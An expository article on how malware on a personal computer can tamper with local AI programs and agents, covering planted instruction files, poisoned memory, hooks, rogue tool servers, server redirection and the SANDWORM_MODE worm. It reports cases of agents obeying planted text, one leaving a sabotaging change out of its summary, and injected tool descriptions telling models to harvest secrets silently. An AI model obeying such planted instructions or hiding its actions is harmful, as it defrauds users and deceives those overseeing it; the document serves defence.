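# Malware on personal computers and tampering with locally running AI software

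## The computer, its privilege levels and the parts of a local AI program

Malware is software that acts against the interests of a computer's owner. For decades it has stolen passwords, locked files for ransom and tampered with online banking sessions. Personal computers now also run AI software that reads the owner's documents, answers questions about them and increasingly acts on the answers. Malware that controls the computer can alter what this software reads, its settings, its model and the words that appear on the screen.

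A language model produces text piece by piece, computing each piece from the text so far using billions of learned numbers called weights. Some programs run the model on the user's computer, while others send each request to a model on a company's server and do the rest of the work locally. Many of these programs are agents, which can open files, send mail or run commands, whereas a plain chat program can only reply. The term *local AI program* covers all of these because the part that works with the user's files and screen is always on the user's computer.

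*Tampering* means altering what a program receives, does or shows. Malware that changes a figure in an answer is tampering, while copying the chat history is data theft. The same access often allows both. A thief has to use stolen data to do damage, but a user who believes an altered answer may do the damage herself by paying the wrong account or sending the wrong file.

### Levels of control

The processor in a Windows computer runs code in two modes, according to Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode*. Applications run in user mode. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, as do many drivers, the programs that operate hardware. A program in user mode uses files, the screen and the network through the kernel, which carries out each operation and returns the result. Windows gives each application a private range of memory that, according to Microsoft, other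 applications cannot modify. But all kernel-mode code shares one address space, so a faulty or hostile driver can overwrite other drivers and the operating system.

Operating systems further divide user mode by account. A program normally gets the rights of the person who starts it, even if it is malware that she started by mistake. Such malware can read and change her documents and most of what an AI program keeps in her account, such as stored instructions, notes carried over between conversations, settings and transcripts. Windows and Linux attach the right to change a file mainly to the account and much less to the individual program, so much tampering with an AI program needs no special privileges. In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows*, Microsoft promises to defend the boundary between users and the boundary around an app in a sandbox (a confined space with limited access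 to the rest of the system). Windows also has a feature that guards chosen folders against suspicious programs, but Microsoft lists it among extras whose flaws it does not promise to fix.

Administrator privileges, or root on Linux and macOS, let a program change nearly any program, setting or file on the computer, whoever owns it. Malware with these privileges can replace the AI program with an altered copy, change settings for every user and weaken the security software. On Windows, an ordinary program needs the user to approve a consent prompt before it gets these privileges. Microsoft also treats this prompt as an extra layer of protection. Honest installers show the same prompt, so users often approve it for a fake installer too.

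Malware in the kernel runs beneath every program on the computer. In *Forget vulnerable drivers*, a 2023 article for the security company Elastic, Gabriel Landau says that an attacker there can block the reports that security software depends on, hide files and running programs, and read and write all of the computer's physical memory. With that memory access, malware can read or change an AI program's partly assembled request, its answer before it reaches the screen and any weights in main memory. Part of the graphics card's driver also runs in kernel mode, so malware there can reach weights in graphics memory too. Because programs get their files through the kernel, the malware can also give a program different contents from those on the disk.

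Firmware, the code stored in the computer's own chips, sits below the kernel and starts before the operating system. Malware that runs at this stage can alter the kernel as it loads, and malware stored in the chips can survive a reinstallation of the operating system. Secure Boot, a feature of modern computers, is meant to let only authorized code run this early. Landau recalls that malware with administrator privileges could once install its own boot loader (the program that starts the operating system), and that Secure Boot and related measures were introduced to protect the startup process. An attacker who wants to tamper with an AI program would use firmware mainly to make the malware persist, since the kernel can already reach every unprotected part of the program.

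### From administrator to kernel

Microsoft's official position is that the separation between administrator privileges and kernel control on Windows is not a security boundary, even though kernel control looks like a much higher level of privilege.

The company uses that phrase for a line between code with different levels of trust. Microsoft intends to issue a security update for any sufficiently severe flaw that lets someone cross such a line. Its list of boundaries includes the line that keeps a program *without* administrator privileges out of the kernel. The line between administrator and kernel is in a separate table of things that people commonly mistake for boundaries. Microsoft's reason is that administrators belong to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must all be sound for its security promises to hold. An administrator can disable security features and uninstall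 security updates, and can therefore undo any isolation meant to keep administrators out.

This position affects which flaws Microsoft fixes. In September 2022, Landau reported two flaws that together gave an attacker with administrator privileges access to the kernel. Microsoft's security response team understood the report but closed the case because the attack required administrator privileges to begin with. More than eleven months later, neither flaw had been fixed. Landau objects that Microsoft does defend the boundary between administrator and kernel, despite disclaiming it. Since 2007 it has refused to let administrators load unsigned drivers into the 64-bit kernel, and since a 2022 release of Windows 11 it has by default blocked a list of signed drivers with known vulnerabilities. It seems odd to block a driver because it gives access to the kernel but leave a flaw in Windows that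 has the same effect.

That complaint about priorities is fair, but users of AI programs should still assume that malware with administrator privileges can get into the kernel. Landau expects the defence of the kernel against administrators to remain an arms race that nobody wins outright. He and Microsoft disagree about how difficult the step from administrator to kernel should be, but neither offers any assurance that malware will be unable to take it. Linux is similar in its usual configuration, where root can load code into the kernel. Apple restricts root more tightly on macOS.

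Microsoft's waiver for administrators covers only the ordinary Windows kernel, which it calls the NT kernel. Newer versions of Windows can also run a small Secure Kernel, which a hypervisor (a layer of software beneath the operating system) keeps separate from the NT kernel. Certain enclaves, which are regions of memory that even the NT kernel cannot access, depend on this separation. Microsoft added the Secure Kernel to its kernel boundary in an October 2024 revision.

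### One request through a local AI program

Suppose a user receives a supplier's invoice for 1,840 euros, payable to an account ending in 4471. She asks her AI assistant to read the invoice and prepare the payment. The assistant is an agent that can open files and fill in a payment form, and she will look at the form before she approves it. An attacker who controls malware on her computer wants the money to go to an account ending in 9026 instead.

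Her request passes through a chain of ordinary software before the form is finished. Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, a survey of threats to systems built on language models, define such a system as a set of components around a model, including the user interface, databases and the modules that process input and output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, list the parts of an agent. One part builds the prompt, the text that goes to the model, and another parses the reply. A dispatcher carries out tool calls, a loader brings in skills (add-on packages for particular tasks), a writer updates the stored memory, a network client handles outside connections, and a permission gate allows or blocks actions. In the agents they describe, all of these parts run with the full rights of the user who started the program, and no internal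 boundary contains a fault in any one of them. The model's good conduct therefore gives only limited protection, because a dangerous action can still go ahead if the model refuses it but the parser drops the refusal.

OpenClaw, a widely used agent that people install on their own computers, keeps several text files in its working folder. According to its documentation, these files hold operating instructions and memory, the agent's persona and its limits, notes on tools, and a profile of the user. The user can edit the files, and OpenClaw inserts their contents into the prompt on the first turn of every new session. It also stores transcripts of past sessions on the disk.

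Next the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model will get for one answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer while its model normally runs on a server. The local program gathers general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may do without asking, any further instructions from the user's settings, and some facts about the computer, then adds the user's message. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System messages rank highest, then developer messages, then user messages. Text from one of the settings is given the developer role, so a line in a Codex settings file can outrank what the user has just typed.

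The model then computes its output. If it runs locally, its weights are stored in a file on the disk, often several gigabytes in size. Eight billion weights at four bits each, for example, take up about four gigabytes. The program loads the weights into main memory or the graphics card's memory. It converts the context into tokens, which are whole numbers that each stand for a fragment of text, uses the weights to compute new tokens, and converts those back into text.

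For the invoice, the model's first output is a tool call, a request to open the file. The local program opens it, extracts the text and appends that text to the context, which now includes the account number. The model then runs again, and its next output might be a second tool call, to fill in the payment form with 1,840 euros and the account ending in 4471. The program does so and appends the result, and after one more round the model tells the user that the payment is ready for approval. Bolin calls this cycle the agent loop. A single request can take hundreds of rounds, and the local program handles every tool call and every result.

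Finally, the program passes the answer to the operating system, which draws it on the screen. The user may or may not compare the form with the invoice before approving.

### Where the account number can change

Malware with administrator or kernel control could replace 4471 with 9026 at any of these points, or cause the model to do so.

| Point in the chain | What malware alters in the invoice case | Still on the user's computer when the model is on a server? |
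|---|---|---|
| The invoice | The number in the file, or in the text that the program extracts from it | Yes |
| Stored instructions and memory | A false note that this supplier has changed banks | Usually |
| The user's request | Words between the keyboard and the model | Yes |
| Settings and tools | The address of the model's server, or a tool that looks up supplier details | Yes, though a tool may itself call a distant service |
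| The weights | The model's own behaviour when it meets such an invoice | No |
| The model's output | The number in the tool call or in the reply, after the model has produced it | Yes, once the output arrives |
| The payment form | The number after the agent has filled it in | Yes |
| The screen | The display, so that the user reads 4471 while the form holds 9026 | Yes |

Moving the model to a server puts it out of the attacker's reach but leaves the other parts of the program largely as exposed as before. According to Bolin, the server in Codex fixes the order of the first items in the prompt and writes the system message. The local program supplies the list of tools and the general instructions. It also supplies the address to which it sends requests, which the user can change. Codex sends the entire conversation again with each request, because OpenAI chose not to have the server store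 it. The model therefore receives the earlier conversation, including the invoice, only as the user's computer reports it. The exception is the model's reasoning from previous steps, which travels back and forth in encrypted form, and the server holds the key.

The rows also differ in the privileges they require. Malware with ordinary user privileges can usually change text files in the user's account, such as stored instructions or the invoice itself. Replacing the AI program requires administrator privileges if the program is in a protected system folder. Changing memory across every program, or giving one program a false view of the disk, requires kernel privileges. The row that requires the fewest privileges may be enough for an attacker who only wants to change an account number, and some attackers have privileges they will never need.

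Safeguards inside the AI program reflect choices about how far to trust the agent. They don't restrict malware outside the agent, and malware with enough privileges can change them. They may not cover everything the agent does, either. Codex's sandbox covers the tool it uses to run commands, but tools from outside tool servers have to supply their own guardrails. In its default setup for a single user, OpenClaw runs commands on the computer without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes as an intentional convenience.

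### How the malware arrives

Attackers now disguise malware as AI software. Kaspersky (2026), a Russian security company, counted more than 92,000 attacks between January and early May 2026 in which malware or unwanted software posed as an AI service or agent. Fake ChatGPT applications made up 49% of these attacks, and fake Claude and Gemini applications made up 18% each. Since the start of the year, the company had also collected more than 15,000 samples of malware posing as agent software such as OpenClaw.

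These figures count detections by Kaspersky's products, so they measure attempts rather than infections, and only on computers that run those products. The larger figure also includes "potentially unwanted applications", some of which are merely annoying. Among Kaspersky's small and medium-sized business customers, attacks disguised as AI services are growing quickly but are still much less common than attacks disguised as communication apps. Kaspersky's *Malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services surged by five times* (2026) reports more than 33,300 attacks disguised as AI services from January to April, almost five times as many as a year earlier. Over the same months, Kaspersky blocked 414,736 attacks disguised as communication apps, about twelve times the number disguised as AI services. Gibson (2026), in *Massive surge in malware attacks on SMBs disguised as AI services*, names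 the imitated apps as Telegram, WhatsApp, Zoom and Microsoft Teams.

Other sources describe the same trend but give no figures for it. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) reports a growing number of campaigns that use the names of ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Claude and reach people through phishing messages, advertisements and manipulated search results. *Attackers impersonate popular AI brands to spread malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers use similar disguises to spread infostealers, malware that collects passwords, keys and files. The government notice *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* describes a campaign in which attackers bought search advertisements that led to a shared conversation on ChatGPT's real domain, where a false outage message urged visitors to download a "desktop application".

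Genuine software can carry malware too. TechCentral reports that in March 2026 attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a library that many programs use to reach AI models. Kaspersky says the library is downloaded roughly 97 million times a month and that the malicious code could steal database credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Skills for agents can also be malicious, and Zhang and colleagues cite a count of over 300 such skills on public repositories. The agents have ordinary bugs as well. Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw's source code alone.

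Nearly all the malware that these reports describe steals things. None of the reports counts cases in which malware altered an AI program's answers, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They show that malware reaches people who want AI software when they are ready to install something and click through its permission requests. Code that can copy a user's files can very often rewrite them too.

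### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, can do and cannot do. The one below is for local AI programs on an infected computer.

The attacker already runs code on the user's computer, with administrator privileges or in the kernel. However he got in, he can now read and change files, settings, installed programs, the memory of running programs, input from the keyboard and network, and output to the screen. He can stay for weeks and wait for a particular request.

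The attacker wants the AI program to produce something he has chosen, or the computer to show it or carry it out, while the user continues to trust the program. In the invoice case, he wants a payment to 9026. In other cases, he could want slanted advice, a weakness in generated code or a warning that never appears. He may also want to steal data, which is a separate aim.

This attacker does not control systems outside the computer, such as the model provider's servers, the bank's systems or the user's phone. He also cannot forge a software maker's digital signature, break sound encryption or alter the processor's design, and he has not broken into an enclave. The bank can therefore send the number it actually received to the user's phone, where the malware cannot change it. An attacker with only ordinary user privileges is weaker but can do some of the same things. An attacker who controls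 the firmware is stronger and can defeat some protections that work against an attacker who controls only the kernel.

Most research on agent security concerns prompt injection, in which an outsider with no access to the computer places text where the agent will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, the supplier's invoice could contain a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and this could work even on a computer with no malware. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) studies what an agent can do to its own stored files after a prompt injection. It treats the kernel as trusted and puts direct access to the computer out of scope. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) also considers attackers who distribute altered plugins, but assumes that none of the attackers it considers can compromise the trusted computing base. *Agent-Warden* (2026), a monitor that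 records which files an agent's processes touch, works from inside the Linux kernel and assumes that the adversary has not yet gained kernel privileges.

These limits are sensible for the problems the papers address, but they mean that a good result in such a paper is no evidence about an infected computer. A monitor that relies on the kernel for its observations has no other source for them when malware controls the kernel. The makers of agents set similar limits. OpenClaw treats anyone who can modify the agent's state or settings on the computer as a trusted operator, so malware with that ability is outside the project's scope. Browser makers exclude infected computers in a similar way.

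One kind of attack can lead to the other. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tests whether planted text can get an agent to install malware on its user's machine. The attack is prompt injection until the malware is installed, and afterwards the attacker has code on the computer. Malicious tools are also close to the boundary between the two kinds. *MalTool* (2026) points out that users start traditional malware themselves, whereas the agent starts a malicious tool in the course of its work, and the tool inherits the agent's access to files, memory and credentials. Once running, the tool can do what other malware with the same privileges can do.

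A model can also be poisoned before download, when someone alters the weights or the data used to train them. Every user who downloads the model then gets the same flaw. The file may still match the publisher's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes, because the publisher's own copy is poisoned. Malware on a computer instead alters a sound file after download, and only for that user. Checking where a model came from helps against poisoned downloads but does little against an infected computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a known origin cannot by itself make an agent safe, since malware on the computer can take over a clean one.

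Its example is the compromise of the Nx package, a tool for software developers, in August 2025. The malicious code searched developers' computers for credentials and published them in repositories under the victims' own accounts. It also looked for AI command-line tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and tried to start them with their permission checks off, so that they would help it find sensitive files. The malware used AI but did not need to change the models, and the attackers wanted the files and had no interest in what the assistants told their owners. Still, the line between using an AI program and tampering with it is not sharp. Starting an agent without its permission checks sets an option for that run, and malware that can do that once may be able to make the setting permanent.

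## Changing what the AI is given to read

An attacker who wants the invoice payment to go to 9026 can change the text the model works from. *Input tampering* is a change to the context that leaves the model's weights and the AI program's code intact. The model and the program still work correctly, but the result is wrong because the context contains a false fact or an instruction that the user never gave. Comparing the program and the weights with the makers' originals would therefore not reveal the tampering.

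### Why the model cannot tell who wrote the text

The model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which don't record where they came from. The words "this supplier has changed banks" become the same tokens whether the user typed them or malware inserted them. Role labels don't prove origin either, because the local program assigns them. If malware adds a sentence to the user's message before the program labels it, the added sentence is also labeled as the user's.

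The model can still detect that an instruction is odd, harmful or inconsistent with the rest of the context, which helps against a clumsy attacker. But an attacker who can read the user's files can learn the user's suppliers and writing style, and make the false text match them.

A remote attacker who uses prompt injection has a harder job because his text arrives in outside content, such as a web page or an email. The program that fetches this content can scan it or label it as untrusted, and training may have made the model less likely to follow instructions in it. These defences can fail. The Hacker News' *Top AI Agents Built to Catch Malicious Code Can Be Tricked* (2026) describes a plain-looking note in a software project that led four different models to run an attacker's program, although Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had stopped a cruder attempt.

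Labels can make a large difference, though. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used outside documents to plant false memories about a user, then tested several defences. One wrapped the outside text in tags that marked it as untrusted and told the model not to form memories from it. For false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, this cut the success rate from 99.8% to 4.6% on GPT-5.5, but only from 96.2% to 78.8% on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Malware on the computer avoids this defence altogether because it changes the user's own messages and notes, which the AI software wouldn't tag as untrusted.

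### Requests, documents, sound and pictures

The live prompt is the user's request on its way to the model. Malware that has only the user's privileges can often change the clipboard or send fake keystrokes, but the result appears in the text box, where she may notice it. Malware generally has to alter the AI program's memory to change the request after she presses Enter. Administrator privileges are normally enough for that, and kernel control makes it easier. The change affects that request and any later turns of the conversation that include it. The chat window can still show what she typed, because chat windows seldom display the whole context.

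Some agents have features that make it easier to add text to what the model reads. Claude Code lets the user register a small program that runs before every prompt and whose output goes into the context. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco showed that code with the user's ordinary privileges could register such a program. The attacker's text then accompanied every request in every project, even after a restart. Registering the program changes the agent's settings, but the model receives only extra input.

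Malware can change a document on the disk or while a program is reading it. Malware with the user's privileges can edit the invoice file, and anyone who opens it will then see the false number. Malware in the kernel can instead give false contents to the AI program alone. The user's PDF viewer still gets the true invoice, so opening it will show her that the numbers differ but not why the assistant chose 9026.

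A document can also contain instructions that an AI agent will follow. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes an experiment on 500 README files, the setup guides that accompany software projects. Researchers added a step that sent private files to an outside server, and agents carried it out in up to 85% of cases. Fifteen people then reviewed three documents each for anything unusual, and none identified the malicious step. The sample is small, but these reviewers knew to look for something unusual, and most users will read a setup guide less carefully.

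Malware can also change camera and microphone input, either by altering a recording in the AI program's memory or by installing a driver that presents prepared video as if it came from a camera. Installing a driver usually requires administrator privileges. The change lasts for one recording or one session. A user who sees a transcript of her speech may notice a wrong word, and a camera preview may reveal a false picture, unless the malware alters only the copy that goes to the model. If she held a paper invoice up to the camera, the attacker would have to repaint four digits in a moving image, which is much harder than editing a text file. The experiments on instruction files and stored memory all use text, so they don't measure how often attacks on camera or microphone input succeed.

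### Standing instructions

Coding agents look for an instruction file in the folder where they work. Codex reads AGENTS.md, and Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain things such as how to test a project. Malware with the user's privileges can create or edit one, and the text it adds takes effect in every session in that folder until someone removes it. The user can read the file in any text editor but may not think to check it.

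NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a malicious software library that the company's security testers built. Once the library was running in Codex's working environment, it wrote an AGENTS.md file. Following the file, Codex added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and left the change out of its summary, so the developer would have had to read the code to find it. OpenAI replied that the attack did not significantly raise the risk, because a malicious library is already a serious compromise. NVIDIA concedes that the attacker can run code before the attack begins, as malware on a personal computer can.

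This was a staged test. Outside the laboratory, Tenable, a security company, found the Mini Shai-Hulud worm rewriting configuration files for AI coding tools, and another company found a hostile instruction file on a customer's computer.

### The file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026, Forever Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents, reported that it had stopped a coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the agent was following an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings and install the package.

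Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then tried the file themselves. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Codex followed it in more than 90% of attempts, whatever task the user had set. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and they ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The new settings applied to every later Codex session, so the attacker's command would run again in other projects.

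Claude Code did not follow the customer's file. Weizman and Samet wrote a different file for it that told it to send its requests to a server they controlled, and it complied about half the time. Each request carried the user's login token, which was enough to take over the account. The two percentages measure different attacks, so they can't be used to rank the two products.

None of this required administrator privileges. The instruction file was in the user's own folder, and the agent used her existing rights to change the settings. Codex checks whether a folder is trusted before following an AGENTS.md file there, but Downloads passes that check once the user has worked in it.

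Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever suspects a website, because a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and Forever's researchers built a page that did so. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration with a harmless file. These tests show that the route works, but not that this attacker used it. A program already running in the customer's account could also have written the file, and could have put it in any project folder.

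The people who discovered the attack advise against starting a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and recommend reading any AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file written by someone else before an agent reads it. They also recommend checking the agent's settings for unfamiliar servers and keeping approval prompts and sandboxes on. Anyone who finds a planted file should replace the agent's login token, and anyone who finds function-color should treat the whole computer as compromised.

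Weizman and Samet also argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. But the design itself seems open to criticism. An agent's maker could have it distrust instruction files in the Downloads folder, or ask the user about a file that has appeared since her last session. Either change would make attacks from hostile websites harder, but wouldn't do much against malware with the user's privileges, which can write to folders she trusts.

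### Stored memory

Malware could add a false note to an agent's memory that a supplier has changed banks, and the note might have no effect for months, until the next invoice arrives. Like instruction files, such notes are often plain text that malware can edit with the user's privileges. The user can usually read them too, but has little reason to when the agent writes its own notes.

The Cisco researchers tampered with the agent's memory as well as adding text before each prompt. An installation script, running with the user's privileges, overwrote Claude Code's memory files for every project. At the time, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where they had high authority. The altered files presented bad security practice as a project requirement. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended putting it directly in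 the source code and gave no warning.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gave the memories less authority but did not stop other programs from editing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, and that scripts running as the user can change settings and memories by design. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, written by a member of the Cisco team for the software security organisation OWASP, calls the fix right for the path the team had found and raises the question of how many other tools still trust their stored memories by default.

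*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often poisoned files lead to real actions. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini with working connections to Gmail and the payment service Stripe. They tried to bring about 12 harmful outcomes, including financial losses and leaks of private data, and repeated every test five times with each of four models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The researchers checked the outcome outside the agent, for example by looking for a refund in Stripe.

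Even with clean files, the agent took the harmful action in 24.6% of cases on average. False facts in its memory raised that to 74.4%, and changes to the files describing its persona, owner and rules raised it to 64.3%. In these tests, the researchers got the agent to write the false text itself, and it sometimes declined. When they instead forced the text into the files, which is much closer to what malware would do, false memories led to the harmful action in 60.0% to 89.2% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most resistant model in the study. With altered persona and rules, it took the harmful action in 33.1% of cases when it could decline to write the text and 60.8% when it could not.

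One of the defences in the study fails against malware for the same reason. Wang and colleagues told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its own files. This cut successful injections from 87.0% to 5.0% but also blocked most legitimate updates. Malware edits the files without going through the agent, so the agent never asks for approval. A checklist that the agent worked through before acting did better, lowering the success rate of false memories on Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 89.2% to 17.5%. But the checklist was an add-on to the agent, and malware that can edit the agent's memory can probably remove the checklist too.

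The experiments of Pulipaka and colleagues separate the outside attacker from the malware more clearly. For an outside attack on memory to succeed, the system must store the false memory, retrieve it in a later conversation, and act on it. The researchers measured each step separately. For the later steps, they put the false memories into the store themselves, alongside genuine ones. The table gives their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions, when the user's later request was on a related subject and a separate model managed the memory.

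| Model | False memory stored after reading an outside document | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differ mostly in the storing step. Multiplying the three figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives the outside attacker a success rate of about 3%. Malware that writes to the memory directly needs only the last two steps, which gives it a success rate of about 56%. A model that looks very safe against outsiders can be fairly easy to mislead once the false memory is in place. These are rough estimates from a simulated environment in which another language model judged the outcomes, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

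When the later request had nothing to do with the false memory, the system retrieved it in only 13% to 18% of cases, and the agents seldom acted on it. The researchers suggest that false memories work best when they resemble useful background for the task. A note about a supplier's new bank account fits this description well, although an agent that also reads 4471 on the invoice might stop and ask which number is right.

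*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark covering ten agents, found a similar effect. False memories moved the agents' answers towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. With clean memories, the same agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly, so a good score on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist false memories. False memories that appeared to come from tools or other agents did more damage than those that appeared to come from the user. Malware that can write to the memory store can presumably attribute its false memories to whichever source works best.

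The highest reported success rates need careful reading. A separate attack paper, also called *MemPoison* (2026), reports rates of up to 95% at best against agents that store only selected parts of a conversation. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that an earlier, much-cited attack was tested largely under idealised conditions. That attack had claimed rates of over 95% for planting memories and over 70% for the attack as a whole on most datasets. Much of the criticism concerns the difficulty of getting a false memory stored from outside, which malware does not face. For the same reason, ordinary defences against prompt injection offer little reassurance. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that they only partly cover memory poisoning, even when the attacker is an outsider.

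A model's refusal may not end the attack either. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex in an artificial workspace where files that persist between sessions contained malicious instructions. According to a summary by Vaughan (2026), instructions already in the files succeeded more often than instructions from outside, and the most capable models refused to follow them but left them in the files. The model in the next session, which may be weaker, then reads them again.

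### A faithful report of a false invoice

Suppose the malware edits the invoice file so that it reads 9026. The assistant reads the file correctly and enters 9026 in the form. A user who read the invoice herself would have paid the same wrong account, so this may not count as tampering with the AI.

By the definition at the start of this section, the attacker has changed what the AI is given to read, because the context contains a number that the supplier never sent. A narrower definition would count only cases in which the AI reads something that the user would not see in the same document. It would still include false contents supplied by the kernel and text in the file too faint for a person to notice, but it would exclude the edited invoice as ordinary document fraud. The broader definition is more useful here, although the narrower one has some appeal because it picks out what is peculiar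 to AI. The attacker gets the same payment in each case, and a user who delegates her reading to an assistant depends on the file as much as on the program.

The narrower one does help show how she could find out. If the malware changed only what the AI read, she can compare the payment form with the invoice and see that they disagree. If it changed the invoice file itself, the two will agree, and she needs a copy that the malware has not touched, such as the supplier's original email on her phone.

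Even the broad definition excludes fraud that occurs before a document reaches the computer. If a fraudster takes over the supplier's mailbox and sends an invoice with 9026 on it, the AI reads the document exactly as it arrived. The user may lose the same 1,840 euros, but nobody has tampered with her AI program's input. An assistant with a record of last month's payment to 4471 might catch the fraud. It is less likely to do so on an infected computer, because malware that can edit the invoice can usually edit that record too.

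## Changing the AI program's settings and tools

Malware can send the payment to 9026 by changing the assistant's settings, even if the invoice is genuine and the agent's memory is accurate. *Configuration tampering* is a change to the settings that determine which tools an AI program offers its model, which commands it runs automatically, or which server receives its requests. The model's weights and the program's code are unchanged, and the program correctly follows its settings, but the user did not choose those settings.

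### What the settings control

A tool server is a program that offers an agent extra tools, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this. The agent's settings list the tool servers it should use. At the start of a session, the agent connects to each server, gets a list of its tools with a written description of each, and normally puts the descriptions into the context so that the model can call the tools.

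Malware that adds an entry to this list puts its own text in the model's context in every session. If the model then calls one of the new tools, the attacker's program receives whatever the model passes to it and determines what to return. A fake tool for looking up suppliers could return 9026, and the model might rely on that instead of the invoice. Configuration tampering overlaps with input tampering because part of it works through the context, but here the malware edits the settings, and the user has to repair them to undo the change.

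The small program that Habler and Chang registered in Claude Code was a hook, a command that an agent runs automatically at a fixed point in its operation. JetBrains' *Hooks*, the documentation for the coding agent Junie, lists several such points, including the start of a session, before a prompt goes to the model, and before a tool call. A hook can add to a prompt, block a tool call or approve a sensitive action without asking the user. Developers use hooks for routine tasks such as renewing a login.

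The program runs a hook itself, so the model cannot refuse. MindStudio, which sells software for building agents, points out that a start-up hook in Claude Code runs whatever the project's instruction file contains. In the invoice case, a hook that approves actions might suit the attacker best, because the agent could then submit the payment before the user has looked at the form.

The server address determines which computer answers the agent's requests. Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, and so does the assistant that DataRobot's *Session management* describes. A server at a false address would therefore receive every document and tool result in the conversation. It could also forward the request to the real model and change one number in the answer, or invent a tool call. Encryption would not prevent this, because it protects the connection to whichever server is listed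 in the settings. Programs that run their model locally can have the same weakness if they reach it through a network address on the same computer.

The evidence for redirection comes from tests, such as one in which Weizman and Samet redirected Claude Code. The published analyses of the worms below do not describe any redirected assistants. Some companies send AI requests through their own servers, so an unfamiliar address does not prove an attack.

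Malware can often make these changes with the user's ordinary rights, as it can with instruction files and stored memory. Junie reads hooks from a settings file in the user's account. For Claude Code, myk-org's *settings.json Reference* describes one file that controls what the agent may do, which hooks run, which plugins are active and parts of the agent's environment. Developers want to adjust their tools without asking an administrator, but malware running under their account can then make the same changes. With administrator privileges, malware can also change settings in other accounts and settings that an employer has locked.

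### The SANDWORM_MODE worm

In February 2026, the security company Socket disclosed a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that added a tool server to coding assistants. Socket's *SANDWORM_MODE* describes 19 malicious packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript software. Most had names similar to those of popular packages. Three imitated Claude Code and one imitated OpenClaw. According to Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026), the packages behaved like the software they imitated, so a developer who mistyped a name might not notice.

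The worm worked in two stages. The first began when a program loaded the package. It gathered passwords and keys, and immediately sent any cryptocurrency keys to the attacker. The second stage waited 48 to 96 hours, depending on the computer, but started without delay on the automated servers that companies use to build and test software. A developer who removed the package after one day would have kept the worm out of her assistant's settings but might already have lost the contents of her cryptocurrency wallet.

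In the second stage, the worm searched password managers, notes and messages, and used stolen logins to spread to other packages and projects. It also installed a tool server with a name that sounded like an ordinary developer's utility, and added it to the settings of Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Windsurf and Continue, an add-on for the code editor VS Code. The new entry looked like one the user might have added.

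The server offered three tools for supposedly routine jobs, such as checking code for errors. Their descriptions contained a prompt injection with instructions for the model to collect login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, pass them to the tool and say nothing to the user. The server would save the secrets in a local folder, and the worm could send them out later. The worm separately collected access keys for nine AI model providers.

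The altered assistant gave the worm a second way to steal files, most of which it could already read itself. One likely advantage of this route is that the tool server stayed in place after the developer deleted the package, and could collect secrets that she created later. None of the code that Socket describes was meant to slant the assistant's advice or change its answers.

Two parts of the worm were dormant. The first would have erased the user's home folder if the worm lost access to both the code-sharing site GitHub and npm. CrowdStrike's *Denying the Worm* (2026) describes this routine as though it were active, but Socket found it switched off in the worm's configuration. The second would have used an AI model on the victim's computer to rewrite the worm's code. Socket found settings for this feature and a check for a suitable model, but no code to do the rewriting.

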